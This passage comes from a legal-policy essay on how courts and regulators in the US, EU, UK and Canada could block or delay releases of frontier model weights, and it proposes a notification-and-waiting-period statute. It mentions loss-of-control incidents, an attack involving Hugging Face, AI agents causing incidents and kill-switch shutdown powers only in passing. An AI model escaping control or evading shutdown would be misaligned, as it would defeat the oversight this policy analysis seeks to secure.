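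A judge who refuses an injunction can also block the release for a few days while the plaintiff goes to the appeals court. Delaying the refusal would work only if a restraining order were already in force, so she would have to extend that order or issue a brief new one. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit similarly postponed its own administrative stay for seven days so that the losing side could apply to the Supreme Court, according to the federal government's *United States v. Texas Vacatur Application* (2024). Judge Lin also gave the government seven days before her order for Anthropic took effect.

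A judge who has just decided that the plaintiff will probably lose may still have reason to delay the release during an appeal, because the legal question is new and a mistake would be permanent. The developer can fairly object to being restrained by a judge who expects it to win. If the claim is frivolous, she should not delay the release at all. If the developer has a serious free speech argument, the order needs a fixed end date, since each extra day adds to the harm if she was right to refuse the plaintiff's request.

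The parties can also ask for an expedited appeal. Federal law requires courts to give priority to preliminary injunction cases, but how much priority they give varies a lot. The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of courts in 15 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days over Anthropic's designation. In 2020 a California appeals court suspended the order on Uber and Lyft drivers on condition that the companies accept a fast schedule and prepare sworn plans for complying with the order if they lost. It ruled about nine weeks later. A court could attach a similar condition to an injunction against publishing weights, and let the developer apply to lift the injunction if the plaintiff asks for more time.

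## How do courts outside the United States deal with this?

Courts outside the United States have ruled on AI products mainly in disputes about privacy, copyright and sexual images. No reported decision has stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a frontier model. In the European Union, a regulator can remove a model from the market, and the developer can challenge that decision in court.

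### The Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act has the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervise general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. They apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, even a developer based elsewhere, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

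Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. If OpenAI offered its training pause as such a commitment, the Commission might be able to make it binding without going to court.

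The European Commission doesn't need standing and posts no security, but private groups can't make it act. They can use the AI Office's complaint tool or campaign. Several groups campaigned through an open letter urging the Commission to go as far as market removal if necessary (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 against any model. It had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their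 agents had caused and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that investigations could follow (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

### Recalling a file

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market. Article 93 applies both terms to models without adapting the definitions.

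A developer can easily recall a hosted model by switching off access for customers in the EU. For published weights, a recall could mean little more than taking down the upload and warning users. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, an open licence doesn't exempt the developer of a systemic-risk model from the rules. The Commission could therefore still fine such a developer for refusing to take these steps.

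The power to restrict availability would be much more useful before publication. Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 93 does not expressly mention unreleased models, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no power to block a model before it is on the market.

The Commission has additional powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would seem to include ChatGPT. These powers include inspections, formal decisions that a company has broken the rules, and recurring penalties, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. A file of weights published without an app or service may not count as a system, and the Commission would then have to rely on Article 93.

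### Asking the EU courts for a suspension

A developer that objects to a measure normally has about two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul it. The Commission might argue that a mere request cannot be challenged, but the threat of a fine makes that argument weak.

Suing does not suspend the measure. The developer has to apply separately to the court's president for a suspension and show that its case is at least plausible, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that the balance of interests favours a suspension. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable harm because the developer can usually claim it back later, but it may count if the developer's survival is at stake.

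A court may refuse to suspend a rule even when the rule is likely to cause irreparable harm. Amazon objected to an EU rule requiring it to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site, and in 2023 the president of the General Court suspended the requirement. In March 2024 the vice-president of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that decision. He accepted that publishing the information would probably do Amazon serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay.

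A developer prevented from publishing weights would have a weaker case than Amazon, because it could still publish if it won. The provider of a hosted model has a better argument for a suspension, since the Commission could have the service shut down later.

### Privacy cases in Ireland and Germany

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to suspend, restrict or prohibit the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Two days after the case became public, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the court ended the case without deciding whether X had broken the law.

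The regulator obtained a promise that a court could enforce, which OpenAI's announcement of a training pause does not give Florida. But the promise covered the data, not any model already trained on it. Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok-2 on 13 August, while the case was still open.

Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May 2025, using adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, warning that data would be hard to remove from a trained model. The court refused on 23 May. After a provisional review, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had given users a way to object. The organisation could not appeal the refusal, but it could still bring a full lawsuit. In August, another German court, in Schleswig, refused a similar request from a Dutch foundation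 because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency.

### The Amsterdam order against Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, won an injunction in a case about Grok. After Grok gained an image-editing feature in December 2025, people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The Amsterdam District Court heard the case on 12 March 2026 and ruled two weeks later.

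The court banned the companies from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could use it for this. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the companies must confirm in writing how they complied, and face a penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the cap applies to each of the three companies.

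The court doubted that xAI's safeguards worked, partly because Offlimits had made a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing (The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026)). A judge could easily understand this evidence and xAI could repeat the test, whereas plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe have no comparable evidence.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. That seems right as long as xAI can't tell where they live. But the ban works only because Grok is a hosted service.

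Plaintiffs in the rest of the EU can now rely on a more specific rule, a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual nudes. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and individuals and organisations can enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Does a model contain copies of its training data?

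Copyright owners can stop others from copying and distributing their work. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, publishing the weights also distributes the song, so the owner might be able to block the release without proving that the model is dangerous. In November 2025, two European courts came to opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain such copies.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London accepted that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not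 one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

A week later a Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, complained that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that the copies fixed in their weights infringed copyright even though the words are stored only as numbers. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to provide information and to pay damages. OpenAI could appeal.

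The two courts had different evidence as well as different laws. Nobody claimed that Stable Diffusion's weights stored Getty's photographs, while GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced lyrics almost exactly. An English claimant who could prove that a model had memorised her work might therefore win.

Under the London court's reasoning, a copyright owner cannot stop the distribution of weights merely because the developer trained the model on her work. But under the Munich court's reasoning, she has a good argument for an order blocking distribution if the model has memorised her work, since every download would make another copy. The Munich court did not have to decide whether such an order was justified, because its case was about hosted models. A filter on ChatGPT's answers could stop users from seeing the lyrics, but the weights would still contain a copy, and anyone who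 downloaded them could run the model without the filter.

A developer could get around such an order by training a new model without the songs. Copyright is therefore an unreliable way to stop a dangerous release, since a model can be dangerous without having memorised anything.

### England's injunction against a threatened wrong

English courts can grant a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction to stop a wrong before it happens. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker feared that a neighbour's heap of chemical waste would leak into the river he used. The judge refused the injunction because the danger was not imminent. The neighbour might prevent the leak, and chemists might find a way to make the waste harmless before it leaked.

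*Vastint Leeds v. Persons Unknown* (2018), a case about trespassers on a development site, sets out the modern test in two questions. Is there a strong possibility that the defendant will violate the claimant's rights unless the court intervenes? If so, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate, even if the court then immediately stopped any further violation?

The second question is easier than usual for a claimant challenging a release of weights, because an order made immediately after publication would come too late. The first question is harder, because an announced release date is evidence that the developer will publish, but not that publishing would violate anyone's rights. English law also has a version of the special injury rule for private suits over public nuisance. If weights count as expression, the Human Rights Act normally prevents a court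 from restraining publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win.

An English claimant who wants an injunction before trial must also normally promise to compensate the defendant for any loss the injunction causes if the court later decides it should not have been granted. This promise, called a cross-undertaking, usually has no upper limit, unlike an American bond, so a charity that wrongly delayed a release could have to pay for the developer's entire loss. Judges usually don't require the promise from public authorities that are enforcing the law.

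### British Columbia sues in California

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. On 21 September 2026 the province sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the federal court in San Francisco rather than in Canada. The province accuses them of negligence, selling a defective product and aiding and abetting the shooting. It wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and an injunction to prevent a repeat (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

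British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she sued in California because OpenAI had decided there not to report the account. A Canadian court would probably award less money, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). An American judge can also enforce an injunction against OpenAI directly.

OpenAI has asked a US judge to send the separate suits by victims' families to Canada, arguing that most of the witnesses and evidence are there and that a California court can't compel those witnesses to appear (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). It could make the same argument against the province. OpenAI also says it would have reported the account under its current rules, so the province would have to show that a similar failure is still likely.

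An order to report threats would make sense only for a hosted service, where the developer can see what people ask.

### Orders that stop at the border

Other countries decide for themselves whether to enforce these orders, as they do with American injunctions. Enforcement is fairly easy within the EU, because member states generally enforce each other's civil judgments without a new lawsuit. The Amsterdam order covers X's Irish company as well as American companies. Outside the EU, a plaintiff can win in court twice and still not get the result it wants.

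In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a manufacturer in British Columbia accused a former distributor of selling products based on its trade secrets. The distributor disobeyed court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, although no one had accused Google of wrongdoing. Within months, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States because Section 230 protected Google. A Canadian court might order Hugging Face to remove a model worldwide, and Hugging Face could ask an American judge for the same protection.

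Publication abroad can also undermine an order at home. In the 1980s the British government tried to suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, Peter Wright. An American publisher released the book in 1987. The next year Australia's highest court refused to help suppress it, because the court would not enforce another government's interest in keeping its secrets. Britain's highest court then refused to permanently ban newspaper reports about the book, because the secrets were already public.

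Weights cross borders more easily than books, and many come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which all publish leading open-weight models. The AI Act applies to these companies if they offer those models in the EU, and the Commission sent its requests for information to Chinese companies too. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a foreign order against publication.

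In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights stayed on Hugging Face, so anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model without sending data to China. A European court could probably enforce an order against Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, but it would have far less influence over Alibaba's model-hosting site, ModelScope.

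## What laws would let courts act in time?

The EU has given its regulator statutory power to withdraw a model, but American plaintiffs must rely on general law. To block a release, someone with a right to sue must learn of it beforehand, have evidence that the model is dangerous, and find a rule that the release would break. The frontier AI laws states have passed so far help a little with the evidence but hardly at all with the other requirements.

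### What the current laws do

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, largely requires public reporting, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's abilities and risks, but it may do so when it releases the model, which is too late for anyone who wants to stop the release. Large developers also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The California Legislature's digest of the bill says these summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a nonprofit preparing a lawsuit can't get them that way.

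Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly committee. Loss of control counts as such an incident mainly when someone is killed or injured, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified.

A large developer that violates SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 1% of what it costs to train a leading model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The only injunctions the law expressly provides for protect employees whose company punished them for reporting a danger.

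California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If a company is about to release a model that its framework rules out releasing, the attorney general might be able to block the release by calling it an unlawful business practice and seeking an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

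ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for, among other things, its lack of emergency powers. California's suit against OpenAI supports this criticism. The state sued in November over a July attack, and it alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

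New York came closer to a law that could stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask for an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and made the act much more like SB 53. From January 2027, a developer will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

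Illinois's SB 315 seems to be of the same kind. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar national law, under which a federal office would test the most capable models but would not "approve or block deployments" (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Unlike these laws, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it would have let the attorney general sue for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

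If the state had had a clear prohibition to enforce, it would not have had to argue that nuisance law covers model weights. It would also have had a good claim to the presumption of harm that government plaintiffs get under *IT Corp.*

The bill was weaker on timing. It required safety plans and risk assessments before release but set no fixed waiting period between notifying the state and publishing the weights. It also required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, which would not have helped after an open-weight release.

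### The proposals of late 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to report within two months on whether California should require a "kill switch", a way to shut down a frontier model in an emergency (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026)). He also asked them whether independent auditors should work inside AI companies, and whether developers should have to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)).

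Anthropic answered on 15 October with a letter asking that courts have a role. Under its proposal, independent evaluators would report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a judge to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could stop the company from releasing the model, using it internally or working on it further, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*. This was a change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked for SB 1047 to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred.

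Anthropic also said that every frontier developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but that a law that required only this could give a false sense of security. It thinks withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations (Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026)). OpenAI's recommendations of 20 October supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but left out court orders.

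The state's report, published in mid-November, went further than either company. It proposed letting officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would then have to ask a court to lift the order (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw it once the danger had passed. The report also recommended independent testing during training, development and deployment, and power to cap the use of AI to build its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

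None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority" (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

Several federal proposals would also provide ways to block or shut down risky AI systems. Anthropic's draft bill would give the Commerce Department a role like the one Anthropic wants for California's attorney general. Infobae, citing Politico, reports that the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block a release, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, but they have not moved forward (CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should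 be able to block risky AI*). A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order risky AI systems to be shut down (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

| Proposal | Who can stop a model first? | What would a court do? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A judge | Decide the attorney general's request |
| Anthropic's letter | A judge | Decide the attorney general's request |
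| OpenAI's letter | The developer | No new role |
| California's November report | State officials | Review the order afterwards |
| Senators' draft | Federal officials | Review the decision afterwards |

The difference matters most while the court is deciding. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer can go ahead until a judge acts, while under the state's plan it has to stop until then. The state's approach is safer for unpublished weights, but only if "halting" a model includes forbidding an upload. Legislators would need to write that into the bill, because a power to switch off a running system does not obviously include a power to block the publication of a file.

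Anthropic's condition, a near-term risk of catastrophe, also works poorly for weights, because someone might misuse a published model a year after its release, once others have improved it. A statute should therefore have courts consider separately how soon the developer will publish and how likely serious harm is. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion measure the size of the harm, not its probability.

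### How merger law buys time

Antitrust law had a similar timing problem, since companies such as Dean and Bowman could merge before a court stopped them. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which works like this:

- **Notice.** Companies planning a deal above a certain size, about $134 million in 2026, must tell both the FTC and the Justice Department. The filings are confidential.
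- **Waiting period.** For most deals it lasts 30 days. The agencies can end it early, or ask for more documents, which extends it until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. They ask for more in roughly 2% of deals.
- **Suit.** An agency that objects has to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. It cannot ban the deal itself during the wait.
- **Court test.** The judge weighs the FTC's chance of winning against the other public and private interests. The FTC doesn't have to prove irreparable harm separately.

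Companies that close a deal early risk a penalty of more than $50,000 a day.

The procedure works because the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government can win a case based on predicted harm. A law that required notice of weight releases but didn't prohibit dangerous releases would give the attorney general 30 days to find a legal claim that might not exist.

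The easier court test also has to be in the statute, because under *Starbucks v. McKinney* federal judges will otherwise apply the ordinary one.

### The same procedure for weights

A notification law for weights would need to define which releases it covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that would miss some capable open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A law could set a lower threshold and exempt any model that testers found no more dangerous than those already available to download.

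The developer would notify both the attorney general and a body with the skill to test the model, because a single official might be slow or unwilling to act. The notice should include the weights, or secure access to them, and the results of any test in which the developer removed the safeguards. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so that officials can check that the developer publishes the same model it submitted.

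Thirty days is a reasonable starting point for the wait. A federal order of June 2026 set up voluntary security reviews lasting up to a month before release, as Newsday reported, and an earlier plan that the White House abandoned in May allowed up to 90 days (Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). But Judge Lin's fast ruling for Anthropic took 17 days, so a suit filed in the last week of a 30-day wait would probably be too late. The law should therefore keep the weights private after a suit is filed, until the judge rules or a fixed deadline passes. With illustrative deadlines, the timetable might be:

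| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives notice, and testing begins |
| 21 | The testers report to the attorney general |
| 30 | The developer may publish, unless the attorney general has sued |
| 51 | Last day for the judge to rule on an injunction |
| 58 | If the judge refused, the attorney general's time to get an order from the appeals court runs out |

The state would have a week to get help from an appeals court, compared with the imaginary Oregon nonprofit's 20 hours.

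A suit would be justified if the tests showed that the release would add to a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. The attorney general would have to prove this to a judge. A developer could avoid the wait by offering only a hosted version. Officials should need emergency power over weights only when a company tries to publish them without notice.

The penalty for publishing early would have to be large enough to deter developers. Many could treat a $1 million fine as a business expense. SB 1047 tied some of its penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training, up to 10% for a first violation, which would be harder for a rich company to ignore.

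### Objections

Judges lack expertise in AI, as they do in economics, yet they decide merger cases by choosing between experts' forecasts of prices and competition. In those cases they can rely on decades of rulings and official guidelines. AI testing has no rulings or guidelines as settled as these, and its experts are not fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. Anthropic suggests that developers pay into a state-run fund and that the state could assign evaluators by lottery or rotation. These measures would help, but California will not publish its criteria for licensing verifiers until May 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

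Opponents also fear delay. President Trump wants American companies to keep advancing so that they stay ahead of China (The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026)). OpenAI warned in 2025 that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA, California's environmental review law, lets private groups sue and has held up housing for years. A law that set fixed deadlines and let only the attorney general sue would be much less open to abuse of this kind. The argument about China is weakest for open weights, since publishing them gives the model to Chinese companies too. The argument gets stronger if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model during the wait, because the delay then protects nobody.

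Hostile officials are a more serious worry, as Anthropic's experience shows. The Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* reports that Judge Lin found the government's claim to fear sabotage hard to believe when it was still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model. In June, Anthropic received the order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an explanation of the security concern. The company objected, but said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and clear statutory process (Newsday). The best protection against hostile officials is to require them to persuade a judge first, which is a good reason to prefer a waiting period to an emergency shutdown power. That protection is incomplete, since the D.C. Circuit accepted much of the Pentagon's account that Judge Lin had rejected.

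Anthropic's support for such laws has caused suspicion. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hurt competitors (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that thresholds could protect startups. The suspicion is reasonable in the case of weights, because Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and a waiting period that applied only to open releases would burden its competitors but not Anthropic. The orders described in Anthropic's letter to Newsom are less one-sided, because they could also stop internal use and development. A legislature could reduce the problem further by exempting small developers and having the largest companies pay for the testing.

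If weights are speech, a compulsory wait before release looks like censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for systems like Maryland's, in which a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The board must quickly approve the film or go to court, where it must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. A notification law could meet most of these conditions, but a 30-day wait may be too long. In 1971 the Court upheld a law that let customs officers seize obscene pictures, after reading into it limits of 14 days to start a case and 60 days to decide it. A shorter wait would be safer legally but would leave less time for testing, so legislators might have testing begin before the developer has finished the model.

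### Can a state do this alone?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money, out of a total of about $21 billion. The order does not pre-empt state laws by itself. The task force had filed no suits by March 2026 (Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026)).

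Developers can also sue to block state laws. After xAI challenged Colorado's law on AI discrimination, a magistrate judge in April temporarily barred the state from enforcing it (Faegre Drinker (2026)). A developer facing a California ban on publication could argue that the state was regulating the whole country, because nobody can publish a file everywhere except California. The state's best answer is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all such pigs. The comparison is imperfect because those farmers could still sell their pork elsewhere.

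Congress could settle the question, but there is disagreement about whether it should override state AI laws. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that federal law pre-empt state laws aimed at the same frontier risks. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to act unless Congress does.

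A federal notification law would be better than 50 state ones because it would cover developers nationwide and set a single deadline. But if Congress pre-empted state law and gave no one the power to block a release, plaintiffs would be worse off than they are now. Depending on its wording, the law could end the nuisance and consumer protection suits in Florida and California as well as future state statutes. A bill that sets up federal testing but doesn't authorize court orders would need a clause preserving those suits.
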